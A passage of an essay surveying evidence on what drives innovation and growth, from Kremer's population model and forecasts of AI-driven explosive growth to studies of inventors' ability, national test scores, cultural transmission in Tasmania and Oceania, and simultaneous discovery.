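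### A smooth curve or a few jumps

Garfinkel prefers the view that growth rose in a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution. Using population data up to 1700, he estimates that growth was proportional to population raised to a power between about −0.2 and 0.5. A power of zero means exponential growth, so the data are compatible with no acceleration before industry, but not with Kremer's power of 1. Archaeologists who estimate ancient populations from radiocarbon dates have also found less steady growth. *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record* (Roe and Hinz, 2024) describes "boom and bust" patterns after farming began in several parts of the world. These regional busts do not refute a smooth global trend, because they could average out in the world total.

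David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, replied to Garfinkel that with any power above zero, not just 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve still reaches infinity. He estimates a power of about 0.55 for gross world product, the world economy's total output, which means each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a growth curve with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The series starts at 1.6 billion dollars, which is four million people living on 400 dollars a year each, and ends at about 74 trillion in 2019. In the median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman reads this as a sign that the economy is unstable and could explode or collapse, not as a literal forecast.

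Roodman's model also provides some of the best evidence against a smooth curve. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, just 5 per cent of the simulated histories had as much output in 1820 as the real world did. Growth was also faster than the model predicted for the rest of the nineteenth century, and has been slower than it predicted since 1990. Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, but points out that this would not rule out another. He notes that the economist Robin Hanson once extrapolated from past jumps to a future economy that doubles in days or weeks. Two or three jumps are a very small sample for such a forecast.

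The idea production function gives another reason for doubt. If β is positive, so that ideas get harder to find as technology advances, the population growth rate in Kremer's loop is proportional to population raised to the power λ − β × (land's share of output). With λ at 1, β at 3 and a land share of one third, the power is zero, and the loop produces ordinary exponential growth. If land's share is only a tenth, the power is 0.7 and growth accelerates strongly. So Kremer's theory predicts acceleration under only some reasonable assumptions, as Garfinkel also found when he used newer estimates of a key parameter. Nobody knows whether a β measured in twentieth-century America applies to ancient farmers.

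### Why China did not industrialise first

In 1800 China had about 330 million people and Europe about 180 million, according to the figures Kremer uses, yet the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. This seems to be evidence against the view that population size drives innovation.

Kremer replies that his theory applies to everyone who can learn from one another, even after a long delay. Belgium is rich because it has the skills and institutions to use technology from elsewhere, and its own inventions contribute little to its wealth. He also accepts that inventions per person depend on income and institutions, so a populous but poor country can produce few inventions. He argues that these differences average out over thousands of years, but population growth does not.

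This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the theory much harder to test. If ideas eventually spread everywhere, the connected world is a single case, and only isolated places such as Tasmania can provide a comparison. It also limits what the theory can predict over shorter periods. Kremer writes that over short periods, and between countries, inventions per person often vary more than population does. A country that doubled its number of inventors might therefore see no increase in innovation within a decade if its institutions got worse, and a country with good institutions could overtake others without any more people.

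The long-run record is even less informative about the effect of ability on innovation. Kremer holds each person's chance of inventing something constant, and there is no historical population of much more intelligent people to compare with the rest. His evidence supports the view that population size mattered over millennia. Most of that support comes from the isolated regions and the basic logic of nonrival ideas, because the ancient population figures are too weak to add much.

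### How the loop broke

From about 1880, people in the richest countries had fewer children even as their incomes rose, a change demographers call the demographic transition. This broke Kremer's loop, because new ideas now made people richer instead of more numerous.

Kremer's full model predicts, roughly, that population growth eventually slows even when food is plentiful. Population can grow only so fast, because people can have and raise only so many children. Technology has no such limit in the model and improves faster as the population grows. Once technology improves too fast for population to keep up, income per person starts to rise. Higher wages mean that parents give up more income when they spend time raising children, and they may choose to educate a few children well, so births fall. Actual world population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

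In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson notes that growth in income per person at the frontier stopped accelerating soon after the transition and has stayed near 2 per cent a year since about 1900. He treats this timing as evidence for the loop. He considers whether ideas had become too hard to find, but concludes from several growth models that output would have kept accelerating if population had continued to respond to it. However, growth would also have been steady after a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution, so the steady growth since 1900 fits both accounts.

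### Replacing the missing people with machines

Davidson argues that AI could close the loop again. Suppose that AI systems could do any job that people do, at lower cost. Firms could then invest part of their output in more AI workers, and some of those workers would find new ideas, which would raise output further:

| Period | Feedback | Growth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1880 | More ideas, more output, more people, more ideas | Accelerating |
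| Since 1880 | More ideas, more output, richer people, more ideas | Roughly constant |
| With AI workers | More ideas, more output, more AI workers, more ideas | Accelerating again |

AI workers would take the place of the children who survived because there was more food. Roodman also considers AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion.

The new loop could run much faster than the old one, since copying software takes far less time than raising a child. On the estimates Davidson uses, world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent and only a few centuries to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30 per cent within decades, but he doesn't rely on the extrapolation, because the pattern alone doesn't explain where the missing workers would come from.

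In a shorter account for Open Philanthropy, Davidson put the probability of AI-driven explosive growth this century at 10 per cent or more. He gave at least a 25 per cent chance that growth would instead slow so much by 2100 that the world economy would double only about every 50 years. If AI became able to replace human workers, he thought the chance of explosive growth was more than one in three. AI would have to replace people across a very broad range of work, including scientific research, starting companies and running factories. If people remained essential for even some of this work, their slowly growing numbers could still hold back growth.

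## Whether abler people invent more

In Kremer's model, every person has the same small chance of inventing something. In reality, some people are much more likely to invent than others. If abler people invent far more, a single very able machine might invent as much as many ordinary ones. Some researchers have tested whether they do by following people whose ability was measured by a school, a competition or an army when they were young. Others have studied what happened to research when scientists suddenly died, fled or arrived.

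### Finnish conscripts and their patents

Finland's army gives conscripts a two-hour intelligence test at around age 20, and more than three quarters of young men take it. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017), in *The Social Origins of Inventors*, linked the test results to records of education and family background and to European Patent Office data. Their sample has about 350,000 men born between 1961 and 1984, of whom 4,754, or about 1.3 per cent, were inventors. It doesn't include women because only men were liable for conscription.

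The test covers verbal, numerical and visuospatial reasoning. Aghion and colleagues mainly used the visuospatial part, in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern, because schooling seems to affect it least. Finland's comprehensive school reform of the 1970s raised verbal scores but had no effect on visuospatial ones.

The chance of inventing rises with the score, and rises faster towards the top. Men at the extreme top were five to six times as likely to invent as men in the middle. About one in twenty men in the highest-scoring 5 per cent invented something. This group supplied 19 per cent of all inventors, so about four in five inventors had lower scores.

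The link between test scores and inventing hardly depends on family background. High scorers tended to have richer and better educated parents, which alone could make them more inventive, and sons of the richest fathers were about ten times as likely to invent as sons of the poorest. But among men whose parents had similar incomes, jobs and education, those in the top 5 per cent of scores were still 3.5 percentage points more likely to invent than those slightly below the middle. Having a father with a doctorate instead of a basic education added 2.8 points.

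Aghion and colleagues also studied about 82,000 men who had brothers born within three years of them. Among these men, a top score added 3.5 points in comparisons between families and 3.2 points in comparisons between brothers. Anything brothers share, such as family wealth or upbringing, can therefore explain very little of the gap. But brothers also differ in curiosity and persistence, and the comparison can't separate these traits from ability if they affect test scores too. The result did not hold for brothers born in the same year, but very few of those were inventors.

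Ability mattered less for becoming a doctor or lawyer than for becoming an inventor. In a summary on VoxEU, Aghion and colleagues calculate what would happen if every man scored in the top tenth. They predict that the share of inventors would nearly triple, the share of doctors would rise by 86 per cent, and the share of lawyers would not change. Having a rich father, however, helped sons become doctors or lawyers more than inventors.

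### Ability or education?

Different versions of this research seem to disagree about how much ability matters. In a 2016 draft, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2016), in *Living the American Dream in Finland*, attributed 82 per cent of the explained variation in who invents to a man's own education and only 17 per cent to his IQ. The 2017 paper gives IQ 66 per cent. ("Explained variation" is the part of the differences between people that a statistical model accounts for.)

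The two figures answer different questions. The 66 per cent comes from a model that includes parents' education but leaves out the man's own. The 2017 paper also has a model with his own education, and there the share of IQ falls to 2 per cent:

| Version | Own education | IQ | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 draft | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| 2017 paper, without own education | not included | 66% | 34% |
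| 2017 paper, with own education | 97% | 2% | 1% |

Ability helps people get into university, and university helps them invent. A model that controls for a man's degree therefore measures only the effect of IQ among men with the same education. Similarly, if a study of who becomes a professional basketball player controlled for having played on a university team, height would seem to matter little, because it mainly affects who gets onto that team.

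The 66 per cent is therefore closer to the total effect of ability, and the 2 per cent is closer to the effect that does not come through education. Even among men with the same education, a score in the top 5 per cent added 1.6 percentage points to the chance of inventing, a little under half of the original 3.5.

Education also matters apart from ability. Among men with similar scores and parents, a master's degree in science or engineering added about 10 points to the chance of inventing, and a doctorate added about 22. These figures could be too high if people who already want to invent choose such degrees. But Aghion and colleagues cite earlier work by Otto Toivanen and Lotta Väänänen, who used distance to the nearest technical university to isolate differences in education that had little to do with ambition. They found effects of 9 to 16 points, larger than their own simple comparisons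 suggested.

The percentages are also shares of a very small total. When it leaves out people's own education, the whole model explains only 1.7 per cent of the variation in who becomes an inventor, so IQ explains about 1 per cent of that variation. Rare outcomes nearly always produce such low figures, so they don't show that ability hardly matters. Suppose that 5 per cent of people have a 5 per cent chance of inventing and everyone else has a 1.1 per cent chance. Knowing which group each person belongs to would explain only about 0.6 per cent of the variation, even though people in one group are more than four times as likely to invent. The model still leaves out most of what determines whether a particular person invents something.

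Opportunity also affects who invents. Among men in the top 5 per cent of scores, having a father with a top income instead of a very low one raised the chance of inventing by about 2 percentage points, more than three times as much as it did for men of average ability. Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2023) later studied a larger sample in *Parental Education and Invention*. They used parents' distance from a university at age 19 to estimate the effect of the parents' education. Having at least one parent with a master's degree raised sons' chances of inventing by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, even after they accounted for the sons' IQ. If inventing depended only on inherited ability, the parents' distance from a university should have made no difference.

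### Talented teenagers

The Finnish study is most informative about ordinary inventors, as half of the inventors in its 2016 draft had only one patent. Research at the frontier may depend more on people with very rare abilities. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people whose last appearance at the International Mathematical Olympiad was between 1981 and 2000. The Olympiad gives teenagers from around the world the same six problems, so their talent can be compared across countries. The average participant scored 16 out of 42.

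Each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of getting a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones. Gold medallists with a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject, as people with doctorates from the ten leading departments. That comparison relies on only a few winners, because about 0.2 per cent of the participants won the medal.

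Success at the Olympiad might itself have helped participants' careers by getting them into better universities. Agarwal and Gaule tested this in the 2018 draft of *Invisible Geniuses* by comparing people who just reached the score for a medal with people who just missed it. The medal made no detectable difference to their later careers, although the estimates were imprecise. Among participants who earned doctorates at the same university, higher scorers also did better. But scores explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in doctorates, publications and citations, even in a field where the test resembles the work unusually closely.

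The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project, provides similar evidence. Since the 1970s it has tracked people who scored in the top 1 per cent on mathematical reasoning by about the age of 13. In 2005, Jonathan Wai, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported that participants in the top quarter of this group later earned more patents and more science doctorates than those in the bottom quarter. So ability predicts invention even within the top 1 per cent. Motivation may explain some of the difference, since a child who enjoys mathematics enough to practise it will score higher at 13 and may also be more likely to make a career of it.

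But talent often goes unused. Olympiad participants from low-income countries published 34 per cent less and received 56 per cent fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to get a doctorate in mathematics, about the same gap as between two participants from one country whose Olympiad scores differ by 15 points. Agarwal and Gaule did not find that they had gone into other academic fields or prominent industry jobs instead. They estimate that if participants from poorer countries did as much research as those from rich ones, participants as a whole would produce 10 per cent more publications and receive 17 per cent more citations.

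This comparison may overstate the waste. Teenagers in poor countries might train harder for the Olympiad because more depends on their result, in which case the same score would reflect less talent. They may also prefer careers that pay better than mathematics. But the comparison leaves out the much larger number of talented children who never hear of the competition. High-income countries had about 15 per cent of the world's population but sent 48 per cent of the participants.

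Opportunity also varies greatly within rich countries. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, by Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues, found that children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Children born in Massachusetts were five times as likely to become inventors as those born in Alabama. Differences in mathematics scores at about age eight accounted for less than a third of the gap in invention rates between rich and poor children.

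Bell and colleagues think that much of the rest is due to exposure to innovation. Children who grew up around many inventors in a particular field were more likely to invent in that field later. Girls were more likely to do so if the local inventors in the field were women, but the number of men made no difference. General ability explains this pattern poorly, since it would not lead a child to work on medical devices in one city and computers in another.

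This is consistent with the finding that ability matters. To invent something, a person probably needs both talent and opportunity, including contact with inventors and enough money to study. The balance between the two may be different for a machine researcher, because its owner decides what it works on and it does not need a role model.

### Scientists who fled, died or arrived

All these studies compare individuals, so something other than ability could explain part of the difference. Historical shocks provide different evidence because they changed the number of able scientists for reasons unrelated to research.

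The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities in 1933. Some departments lost many people and others none. A decade later, Allied bombs destroyed the buildings of some departments but not others. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used both events to compare the importance of scientists and buildings. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 per cent of its physical capital reduced it by 0.05. The dismissals still reduced output in the long run, after the effect of the bombing had faded. Output fell much more in departments that lost star scientists than in those that lost others.

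This is good evidence that skilled scientists are hard to replace, but it is less clear that their intelligence is the reason. Dismissing a professor also removed decades of training, a reputation that attracted students, and contacts abroad. The world lost less than Germany did, because many of the dismissed scientists continued their work in other countries.

Waldinger's result for buildings may not apply to modern laboratories either, because particle physicists, unlike mathematicians, can't work without specialised equipment such as accelerators. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes a study of fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment produced substantially less research for a long time afterwards, which suggests that equipment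 built up over many years can be as hard to replace as a colleague.

Some of the chemists who fled Germany went to the United States. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger compared American patents in these émigrés' fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields. Most of the increase came from people new to those fields, and inventors who already worked in them did not become much more productive. The émigrés brought others into their fields, so counting only an able scientist's own inventions would understate that scientist's value. But the gains also depended on a supply of people who could learn from the émigrés.

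The evidence from scientists' deaths is more mixed. In *Superstar Extinction*, Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang found that after 112 eminent life scientists died while still active, their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. The fall was about the same for close and distant colleagues but larger for those who worked on similar topics, which suggests that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas and not just a helpful friend.

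But Azoulay and other colleagues later found that after a star died, scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8 per cent more in the field, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. While alive, some stars may have discouraged outsiders from entering the field or challenging its leading ideas. A brilliant scientist can evidently make collaborators more productive while holding competitors back.

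Competition was even more visible among mathematicians. The Soviet Union had been largely closed to Western science, and its mathematicians were especially strong in certain fields. Many of them moved to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that Americans in the same fields then published far less than their earlier careers would have predicted. These Americans also moved to lower-ranked universities more often, and many stopped publishing. The newcomers' work roughly made up for the loss, so a large inflow of very able people did not clearly increase total output.

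The chemists and the mathematicians had such different effects partly because of the jobs available to them. American universities had a limited number of posts in mathematics in the 1990s, and a Russian who got one usually kept an American out. Industrial chemistry could grow when new ideas made it profitable. If American mathematicians were crowded out because posts were scarce, Borjas and Doran's result is no reason to expect the same among machine researchers, which do not need professorships. They would still compete for laboratory time, data and the attention of people who decide which ideas to use.

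### From able individuals to faster growth

The calculation that the number of Finnish inventors would nearly triple if everyone scored in the top tenth assumes that one person's success doesn't reduce another's chances. That is clearly false for some of the outcomes in these studies. The International Mathematical Union awards at most four Fields Medals every four years, so if every mathematician became twice as able, the number of medallists would stay the same. Places at leading graduate schools and invitations to speak at major congresses are limited too. Patents have no fixed total, but only one inventor can patent a given device, and if that inventor hadn't, somebody else might have invented it soon afterwards.

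Agarwal and Gaule reply that it matters who holds the posts even when their number is fixed. Olympiad medallists outperformed other mathematicians by a much wider margin in exceptional achievements than in number of papers. If such people make discoveries that their rivals could not have made, replacing an average professor with one of them increases the total number of discoveries. This is plausible, but studies that compare individuals can't show it directly, because they don't show what would have happened without the winner.

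A more direct test would be to make a whole population abler and see whether innovation speeds up. Something like this may already have happened. In many countries, average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points per decade during much of the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it. On the usual scale, the average score is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. A rise of 15 points over fifty years would bring the average person to a score that only one in six used to reach. Yet growth in the United States stayed at about 2 per cent a year.

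This is weaker evidence against the view that ability drives innovation than it first seems, because the expected extra growth is small. After a rise of 15 points, 26 per cent of people would score above the level that only the top 5 per cent used to reach. If people above that level kept inventing at the rate of the top Finnish scorers, and everyone else at the average rate of the remaining men, the share of inventors would rise from about 1.3 to 2.2 per cent. That is roughly 60 per cent more inventors, or slightly less than 1 per cent a year over fifty years.

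With the ratio of one third from Charles Jones's growth accounting, the extra inventors would have added only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. Other changes could easily have hidden an effect of that size, so the fact that growth did not accelerate rules out a very large effect of ability on growth, but not the moderate one that the Finnish data suggest.

Counting these gains in ability would also raise the estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find. If researchers were becoming abler, total research input grew faster than their number, and the same technological growth took even more effort than economists have measured. With research input growing by about 4 per cent a year instead of 3, a β of 3 would become nearly 4. So if rising ability contributed to past growth, each further advance is harder than it seemed, and future gains from machine intelligence are also smaller.

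It is also possible that people did not become much abler. Flynn doubted that earlier generations were as limited as their scores would imply by today's standards. He thought people had become more used to the kind of abstract classification the tests require. Some studies found the largest gains among low scorers, who are less likely to become inventors. If the tests exaggerate the change in ability, the Flynn effect is weak evidence for or against a link between ability and innovation, and comparisons of test scores between countries are also harder to trust.

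### The dispute over national test scores

Economists have nevertheless made many such comparisons. The best known are by Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann, who used international school tests in mathematics and science. In their work on about 50 countries between 1960 and 2000, a one-standard-deviation difference in pupils' scores was associated with about 2 percentage points of extra growth per year. Once they included test scores, years of schooling no longer predicted growth.

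Garett Jones, in *Cognitive Ability and Technology Diffusion*, compared countries' IQ scores with their growth in total factor productivity between 1960 and 1995. In his model, people's skills help a country both produce new ideas and adopt ideas from the leading economy. Each extra IQ point was associated with about 0.09 percentage points of faster productivity growth a year, and a 15-point gap with 1.4 percentage points. In the long run, each IQ point corresponded to 7.4 per cent higher productivity. National IQ predicted growth better than years of schooling did.

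These numbers are far larger than the Finnish evidence would suggest. They are also large compared with the differences between individuals within a country, where one more IQ point goes with wages only about 1 per cent higher. Garett Jones and others who accept the national figures explain the gap by spillovers. They argue that people in high-scoring countries save more, cooperate more easily and choose better policies, which benefits everyone around them. Alternatively, the national comparisons may exaggerate the effect of ability.

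Reverse causation is one possible explanation for the link between test scores and growth. Countries that grow richer can afford better food, health care and schools, all of which can raise scores. Garett Jones addresses this by using only scores from before 1970, and he still finds the link. But that leaves him with at most 25 countries, and some of those tests took place after the growth period had started. He also checks the result against 67 other possible causes of growth, including climate, politics and geography, and IQ remains significant each time. But he adds these six at a time in alphabetical order, so he might never test a combination that matters.

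Hanushek and Woessmann have a better answer to reverse causation. They compared immigrants to the United States who had gone to school in their home country with immigrants from the same country who had gone to American schools. Those educated in their home country earned more if it had high test scores, but its scores made no such difference to those educated in America. Neither growth in the home country nor a national culture that both groups share can explain this. It shows that good schools raise earnings in an advanced economy, although most of these immigrants were not inventors or scientists.

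Poor data are a bigger problem for the IQ studies. Garett Jones uses scores that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen collected from hundreds of studies of very uneven quality. For countries with no tests, they estimated scores from those of neighbouring countries. The data are weakest for sub-Saharan Africa, where Jones's model also makes its most dramatic prediction. It implies that countries with an average IQ below about 72 will keep falling further behind the United States, and nearly every African country in his data is below that cutoff. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the African studies in 2010 and concluded that Lynn and Vanhanen had left out many higher results and that the average was closer to 80. Correcting the scores would also move the cutoff, so comparing the new scores with the old cutoff wouldn't show which countries would keep falling behind.

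Garett Jones writes that environmental causes may fully explain national differences in IQ scores, and he cites the Flynn effect, the rise in scores over the twentieth century, as a reason to think that scores respond to living conditions. But the Flynn effect is also a problem for his estimate. If 15 more IQ points added 1.4 percentage points to annual productivity growth, that rise should have produced an obvious boom.

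His likely reply is that he adjusts all scores for the Flynn effect, so they measure only how countries compare. A country with higher scores than its neighbours may be quicker to copy technology from the leader, but this advantage disappears if every country's scores rise together. This defence is reasonable, and it is also the main reason national scores are such weak evidence about invention. Most countries in these comparisons were catching up with technology that already existed, which takes skilled engineers and managers but very few original discoveries. East Asia had high scores and very fast growth, but much of that growth came from investment in factories and machines, and its productivity growth in this period was unremarkable.

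## Shared knowledge, tools and institutions as rival explanations

Vinding credits most technological progress to shared knowledge, tools and ways of cooperating, because human brains have changed little while technology has gone from stone blades to spacecraft. Some groups of people living more than 20,000 years ago may have had brains 15 to 20 per cent larger than today's average. Making even a pencil takes mining, forestry, chemistry and transport, and no single person knows how to do all of it.

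Vinding also argues that if individual ability were the main bottleneck, growth should have risen in recent decades as computers overtook people at more and more tasks. Instead, growth in the world economy slowed from over 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 3 per cent in the 2010s. This argument is weaker if the decisive skills are ones that computers lacked until recently, such as planning a research project.

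The long-run comparison is also incomplete. A chimpanzee raised in a human home has the same tools and teachers around it as a human child, but it doesn't learn engineering. Culture can accumulate only in a species above some threshold of mental ability, though it may explain most of the species' progress after it passes that threshold.

### The collective brain

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, developed this view into a theory. They compare a society to a brain and its members to neurons, and argue that an innovation doesn't require a heroic genius, just as a thought doesn't require one particular neuron. People copy each other, especially those who seem successful, so useful techniques spread and build up even when nobody understands why they work.

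In this theory, some new ideas begin as accidents. Percy Spencer invented the microwave oven after noticing that radar equipment had melted a chocolate bar in his pocket. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when some of it touched a hot stove, and he saw the value of the accident because he already knew the rubber industry's problems. Other ideas combine or slightly improve existing ones. At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, who usually get the credit.

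The rate of innovation then depends on how many minds are in contact, how accurately they learn from each other, and how much their ideas and methods vary. These factors can conflict. If everyone is in contact and copies the same successful person, variety shrinks. Muthukrishna and Henrich therefore expect more contact to be harmful beyond some point, but they think real societies are still far from it. They admit that they rely on examples because nobody has studied a random sample of innovations.

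Individual ability still has a role. In their account of human evolution, cumulative culture was more likely to begin among ancestors who were already good at learning on their own. They also think culture makes individuals more capable, and that this partly explains the twentieth-century rise in IQ scores. If so, some of what the studies of inventors measure as ability is itself a product of shared knowledge. *Beyond social learning* (2021) gives individuals more weight, arguing that cumulative culture depends as critically on flexible thinking as on accurate copying.

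### How a small population can lose skills

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, had earlier built a mathematical model of part of the theory. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the last one, such as the best net-maker. Most learners end up worse than their model. A few do better through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the next model. A larger population is likely to have a better best learner, so:

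change in average skill per generation = v · (0.577 + ln N) − c

N is the number of learners, c is how far a typical learner falls short of the model, and v measures how much learners' results vary. The 0.577 is a constant that comes from the assumed shape of that variation. Skill improves if the first term is larger than c and decays if it is smaller. The minimum number of learners therefore depends on how hard the skill is to copy, which the ratio c/v measures:

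| c/v | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 80 |
| 7 | about 620 |
| 9 | about 4,500 |
| 11 | about 34,000 |

The gain in skill depends on the logarithm of the population, so each doubling adds the same amount, about 0.7v. This matters for the claim about innovation because, although adding minds always helps in this model, going from one million learners to two million helps no more than going from 1,000 to 2,000.

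### Tasmania's lost tools

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania, one of the regions in Kremer's test that rising seas had cut off. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

Henrich argues that the Tasmanians had lost skills as well as failing to gain them. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Warm clothing may have disappeared too, since people probably used some of the bone tools to make it. Fish had supplied about a fifth of the Tasmanians' meat, but fish bones vanish from the archaeological record about 3,800 years ago, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met refused to eat fish.

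The Tasmanians need not have become less intelligent for this to happen, because N fell when the sea rose. By Kremer's figures, their population was between 1,200 and 5,000. In the model, that is enough to keep a skill with a ratio of 7 but probably not one with a ratio of 9.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute nearly every part of this account. They write that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points are easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. A model in which small populations lose their most difficult skills first should predict that the baskets and canoes would disappear before the bone points. Even the loss of fishing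 is uncertain, as Henrich acknowledged, because the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals.

Vaesen and colleagues also object that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the best expert. If they learned only from parents, population size would make no difference. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues point out in their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that the original model already covers this. If people copy the best expert only some of the time, skills change more slowly, but the minimum population stays the same. They also cite evidence that people in such societies do turn to outstanding hunters and shamans after learning the basics at home.

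That is a better defense of the model than of the Tasmanian example. Henrich and colleagues left the discussion of Tasmania to a separate paper and wrote that little in the theory depends on it. Bone points are easy to make, so their loss is a serious problem for the claim that Tasmania lost its hardest skills, and the theory needs support from elsewhere.

### Pacific toolkits and paper planes

Pacific islands provide a better test because there are more of them. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), by Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, compares the fishing tools of ten island societies around the time of European contact. Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tools, while Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71. Larger populations also had more complicated tools, as measured by the number of parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, and a baited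 crab trap has 16.

Population size is only loosely linked to the variety of tools, and its effect is small. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only about five and a half times as many kinds of tools. Yap had little more than half the population of the Trobriand Islands but more than twice as many kinds of tools. In *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012), the anthropologist Dwight Read denies that the Oceanian data support Henrich's model at all.

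Results from other societies conflict. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that larger populations had more varied and complex toolkits among 40 groups of farmers and herders. But Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that compared population with at least one other possible cause, such as the risk of food shortages, and only two found an effect of population. They add that larger societies have more specialists, who can master harder crafts because they practise them all day. If so, population would matter through the division of labour rather than the luck of the best learner.

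Henrich and colleagues reply that most of the negative studies used census figures for groups on continents, whose members could also learn from neighbouring groups. The relevant number is how many people share information. This is a fair point and explains why islands give clearer results, but researchers can rarely measure that number for past societies.

Experiments avoid the problem because the experimenter decides who can learn from whom. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes one by Maxime Derex and colleagues. In it, 366 male students watched a video on making an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew their own in a computer game. They worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 for 15 rounds. Larger groups were better at keeping the complex skill (the net) and improving the simple one (the arrowhead).

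Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found the opposite with paper planes. Their study had 543 students, most of them in chains of eight generations. Each person saw the planes that one, two or four people in the previous generation had made, then folded a new one. A fourth set of students worked alone and made eight planes each. The average flight distance changed as follows between the first and last generation:

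| Condition | Change in flight distance |
|---|---|
| Working alone, eight attempts | +1.38 m |
| One plane to learn from | +1.21 m |
| Two planes to learn from | +0.22 m |
| Four planes to learn from | −0.23 m |

The larger groups began with better planes to copy but did not use this advantage. Fay and colleagues suggest that studying several planes overloaded people's working memory, which holds only about four items. They also found that copies became less accurate as the number of planes rose. In Derex's game, players could see how each design had scored and look only at the best. Contact with more people seems to help when learners can tell whose work is worth copying, but it can do harm when they have to sort through everything themselves.

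The evidence for the collective brain is therefore mixed. The experiments show that connected groups can preserve and improve techniques without an exceptional member, but neither they nor the island data show that more minds always produce more innovation.

### Simultaneous discovery

If innovation depends on shared knowledge, people who know the same things should often discover the same things. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who each discovered natural selection, had both read Thomas Malthus and Robert Chambers and travelled among islands. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and oxygen.

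Such cases suggest that one genius brings a discovery forward only a little. Suppose five equally able people are looking for the same thing, and each would need ten years on average to find it alone. The first of them will find it after two years on average. If one of the five had never been born, the average would be two and a half years. Even if that person worked five times as fast as each of the others, they would bring the discovery forward by only about 17 months.

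Research input can still matter a lot, even though half a year's delay is small. With half as many searchers for every discovery, each discovery would take twice as long, and the delays would add up because many discoveries depend on earlier ones. But when everyone is waiting for something else, such as a better telescope, extra searchers achieve little until somebody builds it.

The sociologist Robert Merton took the argument further in the early 1960s. He studied 264 multiple discoveries and argued that they are the normal pattern in science, since many apparently unique discoveries had rivals who gave up once they heard that someone else had succeeded. He still believed in genius, but in his view a genius is someone who does the work of many other scientists. The physicist Lord Kelvin, for example, took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, and the other discoverers were usually different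 each time, so it would have taken many scientists to replace him.

A list of multiple discoveries has an obvious bias, however. It leaves out everything that only one person found, so it can't show how common multiples are. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price estimated what was missing by imagining 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples. Chance alone would produce a pattern similar to Merton's:

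| People who reach for the same apple | Apples, by chance | Discoveries on Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | not listed |
| One | 368 | not listed |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 1 | 11 |

If discovery worked as Price's model assumes, more than half of all discoveries would have a single discoverer, and nobody would yet have made many others. If a scientist made a discovery, the chance that somebody else had made it too would be about 63 per cent. The true share of discoveries with a single discoverer is probably higher than the model implies. Eleven discoveries had six or more discoverers, when only one would be expected by chance, so many scientists seem to work on some problems and very few on others.

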